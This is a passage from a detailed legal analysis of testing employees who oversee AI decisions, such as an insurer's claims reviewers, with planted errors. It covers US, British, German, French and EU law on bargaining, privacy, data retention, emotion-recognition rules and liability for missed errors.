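A recruit who objects to the test can turn down the job, but an existing overseer may have done the job for ten years under a contract that doesn't mention a test. An American employer can usually announce the test and treat continued work as acceptance, at least where there is no contract or union. In Britain and Germany, whether an employer can impose the test depends more on how far it may change the way people do an existing job.

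A British case helps employers here. In *Cresswell v Board of Inland Revenue* (1984), tax clerks objected when their employer moved their paper-based work onto computers. The High Court ruled that employees must adapt to new methods of doing the same job, as long as the employer provides the necessary training and doesn't demand unusually difficult skills. The insurer could therefore argue that checking AI decisions is a new way of handling claims, and that it is reasonable to instruct employees to take part in an assessment. It would have more difficulty arguing that an employee has silently agreed to lose her position after one failure.

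Texas tested its existing teachers on a much larger scale. In 1986 more than 200,000 teachers and administrators took a basic reading and writing test that they had to pass to stay certified. Teachers argued that the state was changing the terms of certificates it had already granted. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *State v. Project Principle* (1987), partly because teachers who failed could retake the test and appeal. About 97% passed at the first attempt, so the state could impose the test without losing many teachers, but a test that nearly everybody passes may do little to identify poor performers. The test also measured only literacy, which is a small part of teaching.

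A trial round that doesn't count is especially useful with overseers already in the job. It gives them time to learn what the test involves and produces the kind of evidence a British tribunal or a German court would expect to see later.

Employers generally have to pay overseers for time spent being tested. Under US wage rules, training time is unpaid only if it is outside normal hours, attendance is voluntary, the content isn't directly related to the job and the employee does no productive work. A compulsory test of an overseer's own job fails at least two of those conditions. But the rule matters only for staff who qualify for overtime. Many claims adjusters are exempt, so an insurer could extend their working day for a test without paying them more.

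If a law or collective agreement requires an employer in the EU to train workers for their jobs, the employer must provide the training free and count it as working time. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires trained overseers for high-risk systems, so this rule should cover their training. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2021, in a case about a municipal employee in Romania, that training an employer requires is working time even if it takes place away from the usual workplace and outside normal hours. A test at the end of such a course would presumably be working time too.

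### Overseers who cost the employer money

The employer that designs the test may prefer overseers who miss some kinds of error. Suppose each of the insurer's overseers reviews 9,000 claims a year and the AI wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 90. An overseer who catches 85% of these reverses about 76 refusals, while one who catches 40% reverses 36. At an average of $2,000 per claim, the better overseer costs the insurer about $80,000 more a year. Good oversight saves money by preventing appeals, lawsuits and fines, but those savings are less certain and may show up in another department's budget.

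An employer could get rid of the expensive overseer without falsifying her score. It could plant only wrongly paid claims, so that the people most inclined to refuse claims do best. It could also penalize false alarms heavily, or retest only the people with the most overrides. Each choice has an innocent explanation. For example, a manager might sincerely believe that overpayments are the bigger problem.

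Whistleblower law gives overseers limited help, because it mostly protects people who report wrongdoing, and an override is just a decision on a file. In the US, the First Amendment also doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and an overseer's duties consist of flagging errors. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), in which a prosecutor said he had suffered retaliation for a memo questioning the accuracy of a search warrant application. Separate whistleblower statutes may still protect an overseer in a public job.

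Some of those statutes are strong. California protects employees who tell a manager about a suspected breach of the law, even if reporting problems is part of their job. If the employer punishes such an employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation until the employer offers evidence of another reason. An overseer who writes to her manager that the system refuses claims illegally is therefore better protected than one who quietly corrects the refusals. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Under the directive, once someone shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

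California's AB 2575 would have prohibited retaliation against health workers for overriding an AI tool or complying with one, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that he objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. He did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when software informs care. A California nurse now has a stronger claim to make the decision, but no new protection if her manager punishes her for it.

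Newsom's objection is serious. Some overrides are wrong, and a labour agency can't easily tell a brave nurse from a careless one. A well-designed test could help. If an overseer scores well on errors that independent experts chose, her employer will struggle to claim that it removed her for incompetence.

The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), is still before Congress. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it that October. It would bar health care employers from punishing a professional for overriding AI. Punishment includes a bad performance review, a worse schedule or a retaliatory investigation. The bill also covers people whom health plans employ to decide on coverage, such as a nurse who reviews claims for an insurer. Employers would face civil penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations.

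The bill could also make individual testing difficult. It protects an override that the professional judges appropriate for the patient, apparently even when that judgement is mistaken. An employer that failed a nurse for too many false alarms might therefore be punishing protected overrides. Employers would also have to prohibit sharing data on how far an identifiable professional follows the AI's output, except to tell patients about decisions or for legal proceedings. Seeded-error results look a lot like such data. The insurer could argue that a planted error in a simulation isn't a real AI output, or that the bill restricts sharing scores but not collecting them. But a score isn't much use for deciding whether an overseer should keep her job if nobody may pass it to her manager.

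Unions have campaigned for this kind of protection. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, supported AB 2575, which it said would affirm health workers' right to override unsafe AI outputs without fear of retaliation. Its president, Mary Turner, also backed the federal bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that California's unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for this year. The other two would have protected health workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's labour federation, said there was still work to do on health care and human oversight.

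### Must an American employer bargain over the test?

About 6% of private-sector employees in the US belong to a union. Where employees have a union, federal labour law requires the employer to bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and other terms of employment. This duty doesn't extend to supervisors, but the law defines supervisors by their authority over other employees, so somebody who supervises only software doesn't count as a supervisor.

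In two decisions in June 1989, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces private-sector labour law, settled how the duty to bargain applies to drug tests. *Johnson-Bateman* concerned drug and alcohol tests for current employees. According to VanHofwegen's *Johnson-Bateman Co. v. International Association of Machinists*, their union contract let the company make new rules on its own and keep every right the contract didn't expressly limit. The NLRB still required the company to bargain, because such broad wording didn't show that the union had given up its say on testing.

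In *Star Tribune*, the NLRB reached the opposite result for job applicants because they aren't yet employees, as *Drug Testing* explains (Oswald, Harrison and Woerner, 1992). The NLRB repeated this rule in *Electric Energy Inc* and added that testing applicants doesn't vitally affect current employees.

The reasoning should extend to a seeded-error test, because an overseer can lose her job for failing one, just as she can for failing a drug test. The insurer could then test outside applicants without bargaining but would have to bargain before testing its 60 incumbents. A unionised claims adjuster who applies for an overseer's job is an applicant under disability law but already an employee under labour law, so the *Star Tribune* exception probably wouldn't cover her.

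The duty to bargain requires the employer to give notice, provide relevant information and negotiate until the two sides reach a deal or a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it can normally impose its final offer. It may not announce the test first and discuss it afterwards, a rule the Supreme Court laid down in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962). State labour law covers many public employees instead, but it can be similar. For example, *IBEW 1536 v LES* (2017), from the Nebraska Commission of Industrial Relations, cites *Katz* in a dispute over random drug tests at a public utility whose union contract didn't mention them.

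A union can agree in its contract to give up the right to bargain over a subject, but the NLRB has changed its rule on how clearly the contract must say so. In 2019 it adopted a "contract coverage" test, which let an employer make a change without bargaining if the contract's wording broadly covered it. In December 2024, in *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, it went back to requiring a "clear and unmistakable" waiver. The NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* notes that the board had followed this stricter rule for more than 70 years before 2019.

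If the insurer's union contract says that management "may set qualifications and standards of performance", the 2019 test would probably let the insurer introduce the exam, but the present rule would require the contract to be much more specific about tests.

The present rule may not last. Soon after the decision, Zakluiewicz, Devlin and Stanevich, writing for the employers' law firm Littler, predicted that its impact might be brief because the administration was about to change. Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reported in August 2026 that the Senate had confirmed a third Republican member, which allows the NLRB to start reconsidering union-friendly precedents. The NLRB reversed the first of these in September, but that precedent concerned discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The waiver rule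 appears to still be in force as of early December. Even so, several federal appeals courts use the employer-friendly standard, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis, so an employer that loses at the NLRB may win on appeal.

### A representative in the room

An overseer who fails may want a union representative with her when her manager asks what went wrong. In *NLRB v. Weingarten* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that if a union member reasonably believes an investigatory interview will lead to discipline, her employer may not refuse her request for a representative. She has to ask for one, and she generally has no such right if the manager is only telling her about a decision already made.

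A routine test that everybody takes isn't an interview about anyone's conduct, so *Weingarten* probably doesn't apply to it. It's less clear whether *Weingarten* applies to a test ordered for one overseer after a complaint. National Law Review's *NLRB’s Sobering Decision Permits Union Representation Before Employee Drug Test* describes a worker, Razi, who refused to take a drug and alcohol test without a representative. The company treated his refusal as insubordination and as an automatic positive result. The NLRB found that the company had penalised him for insisting on representation. An insurer that orders a test for just one overseer should therefore be prepared to wait for a union representative.

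Britain is more generous on this point. Any worker may bring a colleague or union official to a disciplinary hearing, including one about poor performance, even if the employer doesn't recognise a union.

### Can the union see the test?

A union challenging a failed result will want to see the questions, the answers and everyone's scores. Employers have good reasons to refuse, since a planted error is useless once everybody knows about it and colleagues may not want their scores shared. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed these interests in *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the closest American precedent for a dispute over an overseer test.

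Detroit Edison, an electricity company, used psychological aptitude tests to fill certain jobs. It rejected some unionised employees because their scores weren't "acceptable", and the union took the matter to arbitration. The company's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that it had already given the union material including two validation studies, 146 sample questions and an explanation of how it weighted the scores. It refused to provide the actual questions, the answer sheets or scores with names attached. It did offer the scores of any employee who consented, but the union didn't ask anyone for consent.

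The NLRB ordered the company to give the union everything, on condition that the union kept the papers away from employees who might take the tests. It rejected the company's suggestion of sending them to a psychologist chosen by the union. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this order didn't protect the tests well enough, because the union might leak them by accident and nobody could hold it responsible. It also ruled, by six votes to three, that the company didn't have to hand over named scores without the employees' consent. The Court considered scores sensitive and thought that asking for consent would have been little trouble. When the case went back, the Sixth Circuit refused to enforce those parts of the NLRB's order in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company*.

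The decision would help the insurer keep its bank of planted errors secret, but the insurer would have a weaker case if it hadn't validated its test. The Court relied on evidence that Detroit Edison's tests were valid and that secrecy kept them valid. It also noted that the union contract allowed the company to use aptitude tests for promotion.

Another difference between the two kinds of test favours the union. Statistics can show whether an aptitude test predicts job performance without anyone looking at individual questions. But a planted error depends on a judgment about the right decision on a file, and an arbitrator can't tell whether the overseer was wrong without seeing that file. Letting a union-chosen expert examine the disputed files would be a reasonable compromise, and is close to what Detroit Edison offered. The insurer could also publish planted errors once it stops using them.

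### Works councils in Germany and France

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is separate from a union, and the employer must get its agreement on a range of subjects, several of which would apply to the insurer's test.

The most important of these rights covers technology that monitors how employees behave or perform. The statute refers to devices "designed" for monitoring, but the courts have long included any device capable of it. A seeded-error system that records each overseer's hits and false alarms clearly qualifies. A Hamburg court decided in 2024 that employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts didn't trigger this right, mainly because the employer couldn't see what they did there. The insurer couldn't make that argument, because the purpose of its test is to see what its overseers do.

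The employer also needs the works council's agreement to general principles for assessing staff, which would include the pass mark, and to guidelines on whom to select for transfers or dismissals. If the employer changes people's jobs so much that their skills are no longer sufficient, as an insurer may do when it turns adjusters into overseers of AI, the council can insist on training. When the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, it may hire an expert at the employer's expense without first proving that it needs one.

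When talks fail, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair can make a binding decision on most of these subjects. An American employer can impose its final offer after a deadlock, but a German employer has to persuade the committee. The works council can delay a test for months and probably get concessions such as a second attempt, though it has no absolute veto. The employer must also hear the council before every dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

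French works councils have a right to be informed and consulted, including on new technology and methods of monitoring staff. They can't block a decision, but the employer must consult them first. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had started using them in a pilot before the consultation was complete. An insurer could have the same problem if it started testing before consultation was complete, even if it called the first round a pilot.

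### Article 2(11) of the AI Act

The AI Act does not replace these national rules with a single standard. Article 2(11) allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce laws that are "more favourable to workers" in protecting their rights when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change this paragraph.

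A union could negotiate a right to retraining, a second test with different errors, or protected pay for anyone who loses the role. Article 26(2) limits such deals by requiring overseers of high-risk systems to be competent. An agreement that kept someone overseeing a recruitment system after repeated failures would protect her but leave job applicants worse off. The union could secure her employment and salary, but the employer would still have to have someone else oversee the system.

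Some union contracts already cover human oversight of AI. The news organisation Politico's contract with its union requires notice before the company introduces certain AI tools, and human oversight when it uses AI for newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken these terms with AI-written summaries of live events and a tool that produced reports for subscribers. Such a clause requires a person to be involved, but it doesn't specify how good that person has to be at spotting errors, or what happens to someone who isn't good enough.

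### The employers' case for acting alone

Business groups mostly object to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act* reports that the Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association warned in 2025 that an earlier version could discourage companies from adopting technology and harm growth. Newsom vetoed that version. Employers have a better argument than these general complaints about regulation, and it is specific to overseers.

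An overseer who misses errors can harm people who take no part in the bargaining. A union represents its members, who want to keep their jobs, and it has no duty to a customer whose claim was wrongly refused because a member approved the AI's decision. The employer also has to answer to that customer and to regulators, so it has some reason to insist on choosing the overseers. It also needs to act quickly. If the supplier updates the AI every three months and negotiations over the test take six, the planted errors will be two versions out of date by the time the test is used.

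But the insurer has its own interest in which errors its overseers catch, so leaving everything to the employer doesn't reliably protect customers either. Workers also notice flaws in an assessment that its designers miss. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software that scores her empathy. A union could have raised the problem before the software scored anyone.

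The insurer and the union could avoid much of the delay by bargaining over the procedure and letting the insurer choose the individual planted errors. They could agree once on how the insurer picks errors, how much false alarms count, who settles disputed answers, and what happens after a first and second failure. The insurer could then replace the planted errors after every update without new talks, and take an overseer off live files on full pay while she waits for her second test.

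## Who may see the scores, and how may the data be collected?

A seeded-error test shows the insurer whether the overseer caught each planted error, how long she took and perhaps which documents she opened. In the EU and the UK, data protection law governs this data from collection to deletion. The United States has no general equivalent for private employers, so an overseer's rights there depend mostly on her state.

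### A legal basis other than consent

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal basis for handling personal data. The European data protection authorities consider consent a poor basis for most uses of staff data, because it counts only if the person gives it freely, and an employee who fears for her job can hardly refuse. Consent would also be impractical, because people can withdraw it at any time, and the overseers with the worst scores would have the most reason to do so.

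Most private employers would rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The employer must have a genuine interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the employee's interests must not outweigh it. Protecting customers from AI errors is clearly a genuine interest, so any dispute would probably be about whether the data is necessary. The insurer needs an overseer's hits and false alarms, for example, but not a video of her face. She can also object for reasons specific to her situation, and the insurer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Public authorities can't use this basis for their official tasks, but the tasks themselves usually give them a legal basis for collecting the data.

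Article 26(2) of the AI Act doesn't require a test. This weakens the argument some deployers might make, from December 2027, that they need test data to comply with it.

An agreement with a works council must still meet the GDPR's basic requirements. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in *K GmbH* (2024), a German case about moving staff data to new software.

The insurer should also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Under the authorities' guidelines, processing that shows two of nine warning signs usually needs an assessment. An overseer test shows at least two, because it scores people and employees count as vulnerable in relation to their employer. Planting errors throughout the year adds another, systematic monitoring. In the assessment, the insurer has to explain why it needs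 each kind of data and how it will limit the harm. Where appropriate, it should also ask the overseers or their representatives for their views.

Customers have privacy rights here, as the overseers do. A realistic test uses old claims, and those files may describe the illnesses of people who never expected their records to be used this way. The insurer should remove names and change identifying details, or invent the files.

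### May the insurer plant errors without warning?

Errors planted in live work are useful only if overseers can't tell which files are fake. It is a separate question whether the insurer may also hide the fact that it plants errors. In Europe, most of the guidance comes from two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They bind states, not companies, but national courts follow them when judging employers.

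In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer read a sales engineer's messages on a Yahoo account he had set up for work, including private ones to his brother and his fiancée. The company dismissed him for personal use of its equipment. By eleven votes to six, the Court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It said national courts should consider whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went and what justified it. They should also consider whether a less intrusive method would have worked, how the employer used the results and what safeguards it had.

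Planted errors pass most of these tests fairly easily, because they involve only work files and the alternative, a scheduled exam, is less realistic. The notice requirement is harder to meet, and employers sometimes cite the European Court of Human Rights' *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) on this point. A supermarket that was losing stock had pointed hidden cameras at its tills, caught several cashiers stealing and dismissed them. The Court found no violation of their privacy, even though Spanish law required the employer to warn them. ECHRCaseLaw explains that the filming was proportionate because there was a reasonable suspicion of theft. Northeastern University School of Law's *European Court Holds Secret Surveillance Did Not Violate Employees’ Privacy* (2019) adds that the cashiers had not used the separate remedies available under Spanish data protection law.

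That reasoning doesn't extend to the insurer, because missing errors isn't theft and the insurer doesn't specifically suspect any of its 60 overseers. The GDPR also requires it to tell people what data it collects about them and why. British regulators similarly accept covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct.

The insurer can solve most of the problem by telling overseers about the programme without revealing which files contain planted errors. It would tell them that any file might contain one, roughly how many it plants each year and what happens to the results. Airports work this way, and their screeners still have to examine every bag. Overseers who know about the programme may be more careful, which is good for customers but means that the scores don't show how they would behave without it.

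A fully secret test might be lawful if the insurer had evidence that a particular overseer was taking bribes to approve false claims. The test should then cover only her files and run for only a short time.

### The ban on inferring emotions

An employer that finds an overseer missing errors may want to know whether she is bored or stressed. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing fraud or financial loss doesn't count. General monitoring of stress levels doesn't qualify either.

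The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which in the Commission's view includes how someone types as well as her face and voice. Software that infers frustration from an overseer's keystrokes would therefore be illegal, but the ban would not cover inferring it from the wording of her notes. The GDPR would still apply in that case.

Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, so an employer may use a camera to warn a tired driver. Attention is harder to classify. The European Commission says that an employer may not measure boredom unless a lack of concentration would create a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals. It also says that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of monitoring the attention of students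 or teachers, so its example covers employees as well as students.

However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not count a system that detects when a driver "loses focus" as emotion recognition. Their examples of lost focus are drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden health problems, all physical. The same camera might therefore be lawful if its software looks for tiredness but illegal if it looks for boredom, although drooping eyelids could be a sign of either.

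The insurer can't justify a boredom detector, because its work puts no lives in danger. A company whose staff drive lorries remotely has a better case, but even if the exception applies, the company may not use the readings to assess performance. The Commission also allows emotion recognition for personal training at a call centre, provided the results don't reach the personnel department or affect anyone's assessment. So even where an employer may measure emotions, it can't use the measurements in a proficiency test.

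The ban doesn't cover fatigue readings, but they may well be health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Tracking an overseer's gaze to check whether she read the medical report is probably outside the ban too, since the Commission accepts eye tracking to detect cheating in online exams. But a log of which documents she opened would give the insurer nearly as much information without a camera, and a regulator would ask why the log wasn't enough.

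### When AI marks the test

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or to decide on promotion or dismissal. If the insurer uses AI to score its overseers, the scoring tool will have to meet the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027, while the system that decides customers' claims probably won't.

Whether the tool counts as AI under the Act depends on how it works. A program that compares ticked boxes with an answer key and counts the matches probably doesn't, because it makes no inferences. A language model used to assess, from an overseer's notes, whether she understood the error does. The amended Act (in Osborne Clarke's text) exempts some tools that perform narrow procedural tasks, but never those that profile people. Under the GDPR, profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work.

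A manager's sign-off on the score doesn't remove the tool from the high-risk category. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences how workers are evaluated, even if a person formally makes the decision. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions also protect an overseer, as they would a customer, if nobody meaningfully reviews the score before the insurer removes her.

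Before using a high-risk tool at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. An overseer who loses her role because of the tool's output will have a right to an explanation of the part it played. The employer must also assign a competent person to oversee the testing tool itself.

The Act doesn't require the insurer to test the second overseer with more AI, so this need not become an endless chain. Two experienced adjusters could mark a sample of the answers by hand and compare their marks with the tool's. The insurer could also avoid the problem by having overseers record errors on a structured form, so that a simple program could count them. That would lose some detail about their reasoning, but with 60 people to test, the insurer hardly needs AI to do the marking.

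If an outside training college certifies overseers and uses AI to watch for cheating during the exam, the European Commission's draft treats that AI system as high-risk. The draft doesn't classify AI that checks homework for plagiarism as high-risk.

### Can an overseer see her answers?

The leading European case on exam data is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2017. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an open-book exam four times. He asked the accountants' institute for all the data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection authority agreed that a script wasn't normally personal data.

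The Court disagreed because the answers reflected Nowak's knowledge and judgement, the institute had collected them to assess his ability, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data for the same reasons, even though they were also the examiner's personal data. The Court ruled under the law that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

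An overseer in the EU can therefore generally ask for her hits, misses and false alarms, and any comments on them. She can use the right of correction to fix a mix-up, for example if the insurer has credited her with a colleague's answers, but not to change a wrong answer, because the test was meant to record her errors.

The Court of Justice of the European Union also said that the exam questions are not the candidate's data. This seems to let the employer keep the planted errors secret, but a record such as "approved file 4417" means little to someone who can't see the file. In a 2023 case from Austria, the same court ruled that a person's copy of her data must be intelligible, and that she may need extracts from documents, or even whole ones, to understand it. The GDPR lets an employer protect other people's rights and trade secrets, but not by withholding everything.

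Suppose the insurer draws each overseer's 20 errors at random from a bank of 400, and the 16 people who are expected to fail all obtain their complete tests. Together they would see about 56% of the bank. If each had missed six errors and saw only the files containing them, they would together see about 21%. The insurer could limit this exposure further by describing each missed error in a sentence and letting the overseer inspect the file in a supervised room.

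British law makes this easier for employers. The Data Protection Act 2018 exempts what candidates record during an exam from the right of access, and it defines exams broadly enough to include assessments of people's performance at work. A British overseer could still ask for her marks and the examiner's comments, but the insurer could probably withhold her answers.

*Nowak* limits the employer's own use of the results too. The Court recognised that candidates have a legitimate interest in keeping their answers from third parties. An overseer's manager needs to know whether she can do the job, and the trainer needs to know what kinds of error she misses. Her colleagues don't need either, so a leaderboard with names would be hard to justify. (Medical results need separate, stricter handling, and a union's right to information depends on labour law.)

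### Employee privacy in California and Illinois

California is unusual in applying its general privacy law to employees. Since January 2023, staff of larger businesses have been able to ask what data their employer holds about them, correct it and, with many exceptions, have it deleted. When the employer collects data about them, it must tell them what it is collecting. A separate labour law lets employees inspect personnel records about their performance, so the insurer's Californian overseers could probably see their test results, though not necessarily the questions.

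California's newer privacy regulations also require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer employees' performance from systematic observation. This requirement resembles the European impact assessment. The California rule would not cover a scheduled test marked by hand, but it might cover software that scores overseers throughout the year.

Illinois regulates a much narrower kind of data more harshly. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not ordinary test scores. If the insurer uses face recognition to confirm who is taking the test, it must give written notice, obtain a written release and publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. The statute allows an employer to make the release a condition of employment, which is the kind of consent that European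 authorities distrust.

Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without showing that it harmed them. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan was a separate violation. Sixty overseers who logged in by face once a day for 250 days could then have claimed $15 million for negligent violations. Illinois changed the law in 2024 to limit each person to one recovery, which reduces the figure to $60,000. Using passwords instead of face scans would avoid the risk.

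New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to notify staff of various kinds of electronic monitoring. In most other states, an employer can plant errors in its own files without announcing it, provided it follows any union contract. Telling overseers would still be wise, since people who discover a secret test may stop trusting the employer.

### Should a bad score follow an overseer to the next job?

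An overseer who fails at one insurer could apply to another that doesn't know about the failure. American aviation and medicine both have national databases for this problem, but the databases record very different things.

Congress ordered the FAA to create the Pilot Records Database after a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had failed several flight checks, and the airline hadn't known about all of them when it hired him. Airlines must now consult the database before they let a new pilot start work. The database includes training and test results, disciplinary action and failed drug tests. Pilots can see their records and ask for corrections. An airline needs a pilot's consent to see the records, but a pilot who refuses is unlikely to be hired.

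The National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990, mostly records serious outcomes rather than test results. These include payments to settle malpractice claims, action against a doctor's licence and restrictions on hospital privileges that last more than 30 days. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years afterwards. The public can't look up individual doctors. Its weakness is that it relies on hospitals to report their own decisions about doctors. In 2009, the campaign group Public Citizen found that nearly half of US hospitals had never reported a restriction of privileges. Some can avoid reporting by keeping a suspension to 30 days or less.

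The argument for an equivalent database of overseers is strongest where a missed error can kill someone. A hospital would reasonably want to know that a clinician had repeatedly approved dangerous AI recommendations elsewhere. But a pilot's check follows a national standard, while one employer's overseer test is weak evidence of how someone would perform on a different AI system. On the earlier assumptions, eight or nine of the 16 people who fail the insurer's test are competent. A database of failures would give every future employer a false warning about them.

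Employers could also use a database to punish people for doing the job properly. In 2009, British data protection officials seized a secret blacklist of 3,213 construction workers, some of them listed for union activity or for raising safety concerns. An employer that dislikes expensive overrides could similarly label an overseer unreliable. In the US, a private company that sold such reports to employers would probably have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which entitles people to notice before an employer rejects them and lets them dispute mistakes. In Europe, such a company would have difficulty finding a legal basis.

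For most overseers, a certificate that they keep themselves would be better than a full record. It could state the kind of work, the AI system and version, the date, and that the person passed. A new employer would learn less from it, because someone who has failed can choose not to mention the test. The employer could make up for that by testing every recruit, which it should probably do anyway if its AI system differs from the one on the certificate.

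### How long should the insurer keep the results?

The insurer has a reason to keep everything, since a regulator or customer might ask years later whether a particular overseer was competent. But the GDPR lets an employer keep identifiable data only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose. In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that named answers and comments are normally no longer needed once nobody can challenge the result.

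Both aims are easier to meet if the insurer keeps proof of a pass separate from the test answers. A regulator may need to know that an overseer passed a given test and when, but rarely needs to see her individual answers. The following periods are suggestions, and local law may require longer ones.

| Record | Suggested period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face images used to check identity | Until the insurer confirms the result, usually a few days | They have no further use |
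| Individual answers and comments | One year after the result, or until any challenge ends | The overseer may need them to contest it |
| Totals of catches, misses and false alarms | Two years | One year's errors may be too few for a reliable score |
| Pass or fail, date and system version | Six years after the pass expires | English law allows six years for many contract claims |
| Planted errors and answer key | As long as the answers that depend on them | Nobody can check a mark without the key |
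| Team results without names | No fixed limit | They aren't personal data if nobody can identify an individual |

The two-year period for totals comes from the earlier calculation that a reliability of 0.8 takes about 180 planted errors. At 100 a year, the insurer needs nearly 22 months to collect them, so deleting all individual data after 12 months would make the measure less reliable. The insurer needs only the counts for this, not the answers. If the AI system changes substantially, older counts become less useful, and the insurer may have less reason to keep them.

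American employers generally face more risk from deleting records too early than from keeping them too long. Federal rules require them to keep most personnel records, including test results, for at least one year, and California requires four. The AI Act's six-month minimum for system logs covers records of how the system operated, so it isn't a reason to keep every test score.

Removing names doesn't always make team results anonymous. If only two of the 60 overseers review disability claims, each can work out the other's score from the average. The insurer should merge such small groups before it stores the figures indefinitely. It also needs a way to stop scheduled deletion once it expects a dispute, because deleting a bad score after a customer complains could look like destroying evidence.

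## Who is liable when an overseer misses an error?

Suppose the insurer's AI system wrongly refuses to pay for a customer's urgent heart operation, and an overseer reads the file, misses the error and confirms the refusal. The customer wins her appeal, but by then her heart has suffered permanent damage, and she sues.

A patient whose insurer wrongly refused to cover an operation can recover its cost without mentioning the overseer, because the insurer owes her the money under the policy however careful its staff were. The overseer's competence matters when she claims compensation for an injury the refusal caused. In the US, she would face obstacles specific to insurance. Many courts let her sue over a refusal only for breach of contract or bad faith, and federal law blocks most injury claims against health plans that private employers provide. A hospital or a robotaxi company would face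 an ordinary negligence claim, so this section assumes that the insurer does too.

### Carelessness with one file

An employer is normally liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability, and it applies whether the overseer passed a test, failed one or never took one. Passing is no defence because the court considers how carefully the overseer handled the case in question, and even a good overseer is sometimes careless.

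Missing an error isn't necessarily careless, though. Even the competent overseers in the earlier calculations miss 15% of errors. If the AI's summary left out the cardiologist's report and nothing on the screen looked wrong, a careful person might have missed the error too, and the insurer wouldn't be vicariously liable. The insurer probably would be liable if the refusal contradicted the first page of the policy.

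An injured customer can't make an employer liable by treating its software as a careless employee. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a non-binding statement of the English position, published in July 2026 for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge. As Whittaker summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system's mistakes, because the system is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for a person who acted wrongfully while using it. If the overseer was careful, the customer may therefore have no claim of this kind, however bad the AI's mistake was.

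Hospitals are less able to avoid liability because they owe patients a duty that they can't delegate. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a hospital would probably be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it hadn't been negligent in letting staff use the tool.

### The same error with three different test records

The insurer can also be negligent in its own right if it hires, trains, supervises or keeps staff carelessly, and the test record matters a lot in such cases.

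If the insurer never tested the overseer, the customer has to show that the insurer should have known the overseer was unfit for the job. The insurer would reply that no law required a test and that hardly any competitor uses one, but following industry practice is not always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the storm warnings and lost their barges. A US appeals court held the owner liable even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A cheap test might also count as a sensible precaution for a job in which missed errors injure people. The customer would still struggle to prove that this overseer was unfit. Without test scores, the customer would probably need an expert to re-examine a sample of the overseer's old files.

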